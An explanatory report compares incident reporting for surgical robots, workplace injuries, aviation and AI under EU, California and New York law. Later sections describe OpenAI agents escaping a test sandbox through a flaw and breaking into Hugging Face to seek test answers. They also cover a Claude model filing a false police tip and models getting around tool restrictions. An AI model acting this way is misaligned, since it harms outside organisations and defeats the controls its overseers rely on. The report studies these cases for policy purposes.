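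Two-thirds of the surgeons felt that a report "writes up" the person rather than the problem. Nine of the 15 trainees disagreed that staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone senior did something unsafe. This matters in robotic surgery because the person at the console is usually the most senior in the room.

The survey covered incidents of every kind, and only 39 of the 116 surgeons invited took part, all at one centre, so it doesn't show how often surgeons report a faulty robot. An internal report doesn't automatically go to the manufacturer or the FDA, so a surgeon who files one depends on the hospital to pass it on.

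Surveys about devices have found an even wider gap between belief and behaviour. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 surveys of healthcare staff, 18 of them from India. About 94% of respondents agreed that reporting adverse events makes patients safer, but only 17% had ever reported one. Some of the others may never have encountered an event, and 42% did not know that a national reporting programme existed.

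*Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, a survey of 297 nurses at one teaching hospital, separated nurses who had encountered a problem from those who hadn't. It found that 198 nurses had seen equipment suddenly fail in the previous year, and 44 nurses had ever reported a failure. The paper suggests that about 78% of events may go unreported, but this figure is based on the number of nurses, not the number of events. A nurse who saw ten failures and reported one would count as a reporter, so the share of unreported events could be higher.

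Only 31 of the nurses had received feedback from their superiors about a reported event. Feedback seems to be one of the more promising remedies for underreporting. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Ngo and colleagues in which a physician replied to every report from a doctor within a week and explained what the hospital had done about it. The share of reports that came from doctors doubled.

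A hospital may also be unsure whose job it is to report. Mishali, Sheffer and Negev (2025), in *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, interviewed 31 people in Israel, where the law on medical devices was not yet in effect. They noted that it can be unclear who is accountable for an event, because poor maintenance, manufacturing defects, user error and clinical problems can all cause one.

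### What silence costs an employer

Michaels (2016) noted in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* that large employers had filed most of the first year's reports, and inferred that many smaller employers did not know about the reporting rule. Other employers knew the rule but expected few consequences for not reporting.

Employers may keep injuries off their records to avoid higher workers' compensation premiums or losing contracts to firms with lower injury rates, according to people GAO interviewed. In GAO's survey, 53% of health practitioners said that company officials had pressed them to play down injuries or illnesses. More than a third said that officials or workers had asked for treatment that was inadequate for the injury but would keep it off the log. One manager took a worker from provider to provider until one certified that the injury needed only first aid.

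Michaels described a manufacturer that tried to hide an entire production line after a worker lost a finger. When inspectors arrived, managers closed the doors to the room, parked forklifts in front of them, turned off the lights and told the workers inside to be quiet. OSHA knew of the amputation only because a staffing agency had reported it. It is harder for a company to hide an injury when a second organisation knows about it and has its own reasons to report it.

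The Michigan study of amputations by Reilly and colleagues makes it possible to estimate what silence costs in fines:

expected fine = chance of an inspection × average fine per inspection

| | Employer reported the amputation | Only a hospital reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Amputations | 575 | 791 |
| Inspections | 251 (44%) | 76 (10%) |
| Employers cited for a late or missing report | 9 | 45 |
| Expected fine, at an average of $2,896 per inspection | $1,264 | $278 |

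On these figures, an employer that reported an amputation could expect to pay about $1,000 more than one that did not, because a report often brings an inspector, who may find an unguarded machine. Only 45 of the 791 employers that failed to report, or 6%, were cited for it.

A larger fine for not reporting would have made little difference. If Michigan had fined each of the 45 employers another $16,550, the current federal maximum for an ordinary reporting violation, the expected fine for not reporting would have risen to about $1,220, still slightly less than the expected fine for reporting. Michigan is also unusually good at finding employers that don't report, because its hospitals report work injuries separately. In a state without such a system, the chance of a citation is probably lower.

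The calculation is rough because the average fine covers every violation the inspectors found, and employers who did not report may have paid more or less than others. Michigan also chose cases for inspection partly by severity, so some of the gap in inspection rates may be due to employers reporting the worse injuries.

It also leaves out the cost of the next injury. Ohio's 159 lost-time robot claims cost an average of about $47,500. If reporting an injury made another injury that costly even two or three percentage points less likely, the saving would outweigh the extra fines, though much of it would go to the employer's insurer. But an employer can fix a machine without telling OSHA, so the saving is a reason to report only if the employer would not otherwise have fixed the machine.

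Penalties for deliberately failing to report could remove the financial advantage of silence. Michaels reported a $70,000 penalty for one employer that wilfully failed to report. The maximum for a wilful violation is now $165,514 (Gilmore, 2026, *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*). If about one in every 170 employers that stayed silent paid that much, silence would no longer be cheaper on average. But OSHA would have to prove that the employer knew about the duty to report and ignored it, which is difficult when so many employers can plausibly say they had never heard of it.

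Smaller employers report least and face the lowest penalties. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors generally class a failure to report as "other-than-serious", which carries a penalty of $0 to $16,550. An employer with up to 25 workers can get a 70% reduction for its size, then 20% off the remainder for a clean record or for never having been inspected, which lowers the maximum to $3,972. Before July 2025, both reductions were smaller, and the maximum for a firm with 20 workers would have been $5,958. OSHA's local directors can refuse these reductions to an employer that failed to report, and that employer cannot get the separate reduction for good faith.

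### Enforcement against late reports

OSHA has not always imposed the penalties its own policy calls for. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers reported between 2 and 47 days after the event. It concluded that OSHA should have penalised the employers in 17 of these cases. Local staff had not followed the guidance on citations and could not produce evidence to support their decisions.

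The sample is small, and the auditors chose it from reports OSHA had received, so it shows how OSHA treats employers who report late but not how it treats those who never report. OSHA did issue 1,865 citations for late reporting between January 2015 and April 2017, with initial penalties totaling about $5.2 million, or roughly $2,800 each. In March 2016, it raised the standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000.

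The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General recommended that OSHA consistently cite employers that report late, and OSHA partly agreed. But penalising every late report while missing most employers that never report could encourage employers to stay silent. An employer that learns of the rule three days after an amputation can report late and face a citation, or say nothing and probably escape one. A much smaller fine for reporting late than for never reporting would give that employer a reason to report.

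OSHA also replied to the audit that employers, not the agency, are responsible for making sure injuries are reported, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. In the audit's own, less blunt account, OSHA said it was unclear what more it could do through guidance or training unless Congress changed the law to let agencies share information or gave OSHA substantial resources to look for unreported injuries.

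OSHA is right that the legal duty to report belongs to the employer, but if it waits for reports, it will miss the employers that don't report, which are the ones it most needs to find. Some of its local offices were already looking for unreported cases by checking with medical examiners, reading employers' logs and following the news. OSHA's point about lacking information is stronger, because federal OSHA has no equivalent of Michigan's hospital reports.

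GAO found that a federal court decision in April 2012 had also effectively limited how long OSHA has to cite record-keeping violations. If OSHA learns of an unrecorded injury from an insurance claim a year later, it may be too late to issue a citation.

### What Intuitive did not tell the FDA

Manufacturers often know more than any single hospital, because they receive complaints from all of them. In 2013, the FDA found that Intuitive had acted on such complaints by writing to its customers but had not told the agency.

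Electrical current was arcing through damaged tip covers, the insulating sleeves on some da Vinci instruments. Between January 2010 and December 2011, Intuitive received 134 complaints about tip covers and filed 83 device reports, according to BioSpace's *FDA*, a news item on the inspection. In October 2011, the company wrote to customers advising them how to use the covers and which electrical generators to use with the instruments.

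A manufacturer that changes a device or its instructions to reduce a health risk must report this "correction" to the FDA within 10 working days. This duty is separate from the duty to report injuries. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), sent to Intuitive on 16 July, listed four corrections that the company had not reported on time:

- The October 2011 advice on tip covers and generators.
- A letter the same month telling customers that the FDA had not cleared the robot for thyroid removal.
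- A third letter that month, on inspecting the tubes that guide the instruments, flushing the instruments, and moving the robot between buildings.
- A change to the manual in January 2013, which included a warning against using the robot for operations through the mouth on children.

Intuitive reported all four corrections on 19 April 2013, less than three weeks after FDA inspectors arrived. Three of the reports were about 18 months late. The FDA classed all of them as Class II recalls. It had already raised similar violations with the company in 2002 and 2008.

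The FDA also criticised how Intuitive had handled one hazard. The company knew that surgical teams often cleaned electrically powered instruments without removing them from the patient, and it had linked 82 device reports from 2010 and 2011 to this practice. It had put a warning in the instructions, but could not show inspectors that it had considered the problem in the instrument's design.

The FDA had dozens of reports about tip covers, and the letter did not accuse Intuitive of hiding injuries. But the agency did not know the company had concluded that the problem called for new advice to every customer. An agency that receives thousands of reports can easily overlook 83 of them, whereas a correction notice shows that the manufacturer already sees a pattern.

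Intuitive replied on 7 June with new procedures, under which it would discuss every correction with the FDA's local recall coordinator or an outside expert. The FDA called the reply "incomplete and inadequate", partly because another company document seemed to contradict it. After further changes, the FDA closed the matter on 25 April 2014 (Hollis, *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections*). The FDA had threatened seizure, an injunction or fines in its letter, but there is no sign that it used any of them.

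Investors may have punished the company more than the regulator did. Intuitive's shares fell 12% in late trading after it disclosed the letter on 18 July (ODT, 2013). But the company also cut its sales forecast that day, so it is unclear how much of the fall the letter caused. A manufacturer could conclude that it should report corrections promptly to avoid a warning letter, or that bad news will cost it money whenever it comes out.

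### Legal protection for people who report

One way to encourage reports is to reduce the legal risk of making them. Under an FDA rule, a device report is not an admission of fault. Federal law also bars the use of device reports from hospitals and their staff as evidence in lawsuits between private parties, unless whoever made the report knew it contained false information. Manufacturers do not have this second protection.

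Nobody seems to have measured whether these rules increase reporting. They are not enough by themselves, because they were already in force when the FDA received no reports of five of the injuries that Cooper and colleagues found in press and court files. The rules also protect only the report, so a patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical records and question the surgeon under oath. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may therefore still prefer that nobody investigate the injury.

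These rules keep little information from the public, because anyone can still read the report in MAUDE. The FDA's practice of deleting the hospital's name keeps more from the public, though it spares the hospital embarrassment.

The whistleblower provision of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Section 11(c), forbids employers to dismiss or punish a worker for reporting an injury or a hazard. After a reprisal, the worker has only 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the Labor Department can sue the employer under that section. Because Section 11(c) covers workplace safety, a nurse who reports a patient's burn must usually rely on other laws or hospital policy for protection.

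Workers told OSHA's inspectors that they feared reprisal for reporting injuries, even though the law had prohibited it for about four decades. A worker may not know about the law, may miss the deadline for filing a complaint, or may doubt that she can prove why her employer dismissed her. The law also does little about pressure from colleagues who stand to lose a bonus.

Support at work may matter more than a right to complain afterwards. Among the Michigan employers that inspectors visited, 51 of 55 with a union had reported the amputation, compared with 200 of 272 without one. Both shares overstate reporting among all employers, because inspectors mostly visited those that had reported. Unionised workplaces may also be larger, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a union gives an injured worker someone else who can report the injury if the employer doesn't.

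OSHA can protect a person who reports an injury by keeping their name secret, and still publish the employer's name, the machine and what happened. In a small workshop, though, the employer may easily guess who made the report.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

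The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of an unsafe event, with a name and contact details.
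2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person to ask questions.
3. NASA returns the slip with the person's name on it and keeps no copy.
4. NASA alerts people who can fix the problem and publishes many of the reports without identifying details.

In return, the FAA does not use the report against the pilot. If it learns of the reported violation some other way, it normally waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot sent the report within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

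NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes when they have protection and a reason to do so. The number of accidents the system has prevented is much harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The reports also can't show how common a problem is. Pilots have the strongest reason to file when they may have broken a rule, so those events are probably overrepresented.

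Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation and other high-risk industries, but Anderson and colleagues argue that hospitals did not copy the investigation and follow-up that make it useful. In their survey, 25 surgeons said they never, rarely or only sometimes reported a mistake caught before it reached the patient. Surgeons who report such a mistake usually get no equivalent of the waiver of penalties that pilots can get for reporting.

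A similar system for robots could collect near misses that employers and hospitals currently have no duty to report. For example, if a technician had noticed before Wanda Holbrook's death that a part shifted by four millimetres could make a sensor give a false reading, the technician could have warned other factories without exposing the employer. Other factories could act on the published report only if it kept the robot's model, the layout of the cell and the software involved.

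Those details can also identify the source. If only a few hospitals own a particular robot, a description of the operation may reveal which hospital it took place in. Removing more detail protects the hospital but makes the report less useful to other surgeons. Because NASA keeps no names, researchers cannot match its reports to hospital records or insurance claims. A system like this therefore could not help them calculate a reporting fraction.

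Secrecy is also harder to justify after an injury, when a patient or a worker's family may need to know what happened. In aviation, a pilot who makes a mistake but lands safely can report it in confidence. If the aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings, including the airline's name.

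## What AI incident reporting laws require

California has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain accidents to the state since 1 January 2026, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union has one reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, though it has postponed the rules on sensitive uses until at least December 2027. Officials will read the individual reports, but the public will get yearly summaries at most, whereas anyone can read individual reports from NASA's aviation system.

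### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them. A *high-risk* system is one that helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, or that keeps a product such as an industrial machine safe. Under Article 73 of the Act, the company that provides such a system must report a *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

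- A death, or serious harm to someone's health.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or the organisation using the system learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

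Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. On the assembly line where Wanda Holbrook died, someone changed the program within hours of her death. A similar rule would have allowed the change, but only after the regulator was notified.

Companies don't have to do much about any of this yet. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in June to postpone the obligations on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Forkast, a news site, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their supervisory authorities by June. Companies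 in the other 18 might have struggled to find out where to send a report.

It is unclear whether the delay covers Article 73 itself. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But section 1 of the third chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply it is hard to name a system that the duty covers. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, simply lists incident reporting among the duties that come with high-risk status.

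The amendments also change who receives some reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office now oversees the system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office will receive serious incident reports about these systems, which should make it easier to notice the same failure in several countries.

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not turn that into a number of days, but a code of practice from July 2025 does. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google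 have done so. From the time a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has:

- 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model.
- 10 days to report a death.
- 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users to report them. Neither OSHA's rule nor the FDA's requires a company to search the news for injuries it has not heard about. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since 2 August 2026.

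### California and New York

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to *frontier models*, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

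New York took its definition of a "critical safety incident" from California. In the amended bill published by the New York State Senate, any of four events qualifies:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
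3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Most harm that an AI model could do to one person falls outside this list. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If ChatGPT contributed to a suicide, probably neither state would require a report, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and a harmful conversation is not obviously a loss of control. The European definition could cover that death, since it includes deaths that an AI system "indirectly" leads to.

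New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. California gives them 15 days from the incident's discovery, which can come months after the incident. An analysis by the California State Assembly incorrectly counts the 15 days from the incident itself. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

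California's Office of Emergency Services and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services receive the reports. The Californian section, as copied on the legal database CounselStack, and the New York bill list the same contents for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list does not include the model's name or version, and OSHA's forms have a similar gap.

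California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the legislature's summary in *SB 53*. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed. New York has a similar exemption. Both states will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

Publishing a detailed description of how a model broke into a computer could help someone else do it. That risk justifies delaying or editing technical details, but not withholding the developer's name and the type of failure. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, also points out that the consequences of a report are unclear. The New York office must review developers' reports and may pass them to other agencies, but the reporting section does not require it to investigate.

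In both states, members of the public can report incidents, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to report. New York's office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report as large ones, but the laws set penalties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million.

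The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered more than the amended law does. It included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, provided the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law repealed that text and adopted California's definition.

### Federal attempts to override the states

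In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and neither seems to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

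The RAISE Act already allows New York to let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict and developers send the state copies of their reports. Companies would then avoid filing under two standards, and New York would still be informed if the federal standard turned out to be weak.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
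|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident; the code adds cyber breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
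| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover for the main high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
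| Status in December 2026 | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Cause, near misses and testing

The AI laws ask more about causes than the FDA and OSHA do before a report is due.

| Rule | Link between machine and harm | Near misses | Harm during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The device "may have" contributed | Yes, for manufacturers, if a repeat would be likely to do serious harm | Separate rules for clinical trials |
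| OSHA | None; the injury must be work-related | No | Yes, if a worker is hurt |
| EU, high-risk | Established or reasonably likely | No | Only in trials under real-world conditions |
| EU, general-purpose | The model must have led to the harm, directly or indirectly | Mostly no, though the code covers cyber breaches without injuries | Disputed |
| California and New York | The event must have caused the harm, except in cases of deception | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit |

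"Reasonably likely" is a higher bar than "may have contributed". Suppose an AI system that sorts emergency calls puts a man with chest pain at the back of the queue, and he dies. He might have died anyway. The FDA's wording would require a report because the delay may have contributed to his death. Under Article 73, the provider could spend days deciding whether the link was likely, but would have to report by the tenth day if it was. If the provider decided the link was unlikely, it would never report the death.

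New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps when the facts are uncertain, but it doesn't widen the definition of a reportable incident. A developer that reasonably believes its model nearly killed someone doesn't have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer.

The gap in reporting near misses matters more for AI than it did for industrial robots. A robot arm that sweeps through an empty space endangers one cell in one factory, but a developer may run the same model for millions of users, so a failure that did no harm at first could recur in thousands of places within days. The FDA's rule on malfunctions exists because manufacturers likewise sell the same instrument to many hospitals.

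The narrow triggers could let a small state office read every report of a critical safety incident carefully, whereas the FDA receives too many device reports to study each one. But an office that receives almost no reports can't recognise a pattern the way the FDA did from five reports of the same stapler fault.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without waiting for a person, and it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened:

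1. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages.
2. They found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.
3. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test.
4. They broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions.
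5. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test days later.

Hugging Face, the victim, knew of the incident before OpenAI, the developer, did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. A hospital similarly tends to know of a burn before the robot's maker does, but federal law requires the hospital to tell the maker. None of the AI laws required Hugging Face to tell OpenAI or the state.

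KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody had died or been injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of evaluation. The conclusion is probably right, but the exclusion is narrower than KQED described. It covers only deception of the developer in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception.

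It is harder to decide whether the break-in counted as deception. The agents exploited a flaw and moved through OpenAI's network, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that they had "circumvented controls" meant to isolate them. A state lawyer could call that deception, since the agents used software in ways that hid what they were doing. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that bypassing a company's security controls isn't the same as lying to the company. The state would also have to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An agent that can break into one company may be able to break into a power utility, but a prudent developer's lawyer could reasonably decide that no report was due.

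The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but it uses the same definition, so a similar incident in 2027 would raise the same doubts. Under the bill New York first passed, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting, because the agents were clearly acting on their own and technical controls had failed.

In Europe, the break-in fits the Act's definition of a serious incident poorly. It would qualify if the agents seriously damaged property or if the theft of personal data breached fundamental rights, but in July it was unclear whether they had taken any customers' data. The code of practice fits much better because it lists cyberattacks. OpenAI had signed the code, so it would have had five days from learning of its models' involvement to report to the AI Office. Europe's rules were the only ones that probably required a report, provided the research exemption did not apply, but the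 Commission could not yet impose fines at the time of the break-in.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover the test?

Some lawyers argue that the Act did not apply to the test, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing or development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". OpenAI described the incident as part of routine internal testing, and said an internal-only research model was responsible for much of the activity. On this reading, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

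The argument is reasonable for the research model but weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, the test did not come before its release. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that probably doesn't help the Commission much, because the phrase is meant for planned trials outside a laboratory and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside one.

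The code's signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. A signatory therefore can't easily argue that an attack during development is outside the AI Office's remit. But the code cannot extend the Act, so if Article 2(8) covers the test, the commitment may not be enforceable. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

OSHA has no such exemption. If a prototype robot arm crushes an employee's hand during a test, the employer must report any resulting hospital admission or amputation, even if the company never sells the robot. An exemption for testing makes sense when the risks stay in the laboratory, but much less sense when a test can damage a company that never agreed to take part.

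### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

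According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, so 81 days passed before they heard of it. The police then found the tip in the website's records. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known that an AI model had sent it.

No AI incident law required a report:

- **California:** Nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. It is also uncertain whether so small a model meets the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.
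- **New York:** The same reasons apply, and the law was not in force.
- **EU, high-risk systems:** The incident happened outside the EU, and the rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply.
- **EU, general-purpose models:** A tip that a spam filter caught did not lead to any of the harms on the list.

A rule like the FDA's malfunction rule might have covered this incident, depending on how likely a repeat was to cause serious harm. One false tip in a spam folder wouldn't cause serious harm, but if a model sent plausible tips to many police forces, detectives could waste weeks on them or question an innocent person. Reasonable people could disagree about how likely that was, and the FDA's rule leaves that kind of judgement to manufacturers.

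Anthropic disclosed the incident anyway, along with others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations in the report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the Philadelphia police issued their own statement.

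The police could have acted on the tip long before Anthropic warned them, so an earlier filing deadline would have helped only if Anthropic had also detected the incident earlier. Another Anthropic disclosure, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how hard detection can be. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

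If SB 53 had covered the January case, Anthropic could have reported it about seven months after it happened and still complied, because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. FDA rules have the same weakness, but hospital staff can notice a burn. A developer that does not keep and search its transcripts may never discover what its model did.

### What is known about filings

There seem to be no official figures on incident reports under any of these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly report by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no such report in August 2026. New York has no incident reports to count yet.

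It is also unknown whether OpenAI reported the break-in under SB 53. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could mean a formal report to the state, a call to the FBI, or both. Because SB 53 reports are confidential, nobody outside the company and government can check whether it filed one. Someone who suspects that a hospital failed to report a death can at least search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device reports.

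States that wanted more information about the break-in had to request it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding it. California's attorney general sent subpoenas and then sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This is consistent with the view that SB 53 did not clearly cover the break-in, but doesn't prove it, because lawyers choose the claims that are easiest to win.

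According to the complaint in California's lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said that every major AI laboratory had the same problem.

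The 80 cases can't be used to calculate what fraction of reportable incidents were reported, because nobody has published a definition of "lost control" or said how many of the cases any law required to be reported. Perhaps none were reportable, and some may have been as minor as an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to open. But if SB 53 had required reports on losses of control that caused no injuries, the state could have had a short report on each case before it sent a subpoena.

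### Records that depend on the press

Before there were reporting laws, volunteers and researchers collected AI incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, maintains the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a link to a published account of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system seems to have played a part. Editors check each submission and group all accounts of the same event under one number. The database accepts many events that the laws leave out, including near misses and harm to one person.

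The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework that lists 29 items an incident report could contain, seven of them mandatory. The items include what happened, how severe the harm was, and which AI system was involved. The framework could let countries combine their records, but it does not require anyone to report.

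Both collections depend mainly on journalists. No news story connected the false tip to Claude until October, so neither collection could have recorded it before then. Makary and his colleagues faced the same limit when they searched press and court files for surgical injuries.

A lack of press coverage can also make some companies look safer than others. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that the others might have had such incidents too. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also listed incidents involving Google and Meta. Reporters were paying far more attention by then, so a rise in recorded incidents after July would be weak evidence that models had become more dangerous. Reports about da Vinci robots rose similarly after the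 publicity of 2013.

Comparing the two collections with the capture-recapture formula would greatly underestimate the number of missing incidents, because both collections find the events that newspapers cover. Companies' internal logs would make a far better second list, but the companies control access to them.

### Proposals for better reporting

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, 2024) recommends filling these gaps by combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. This helps because each group sees different events. Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, and only Anthropic could tell that the Philadelphia tip came from Claude.

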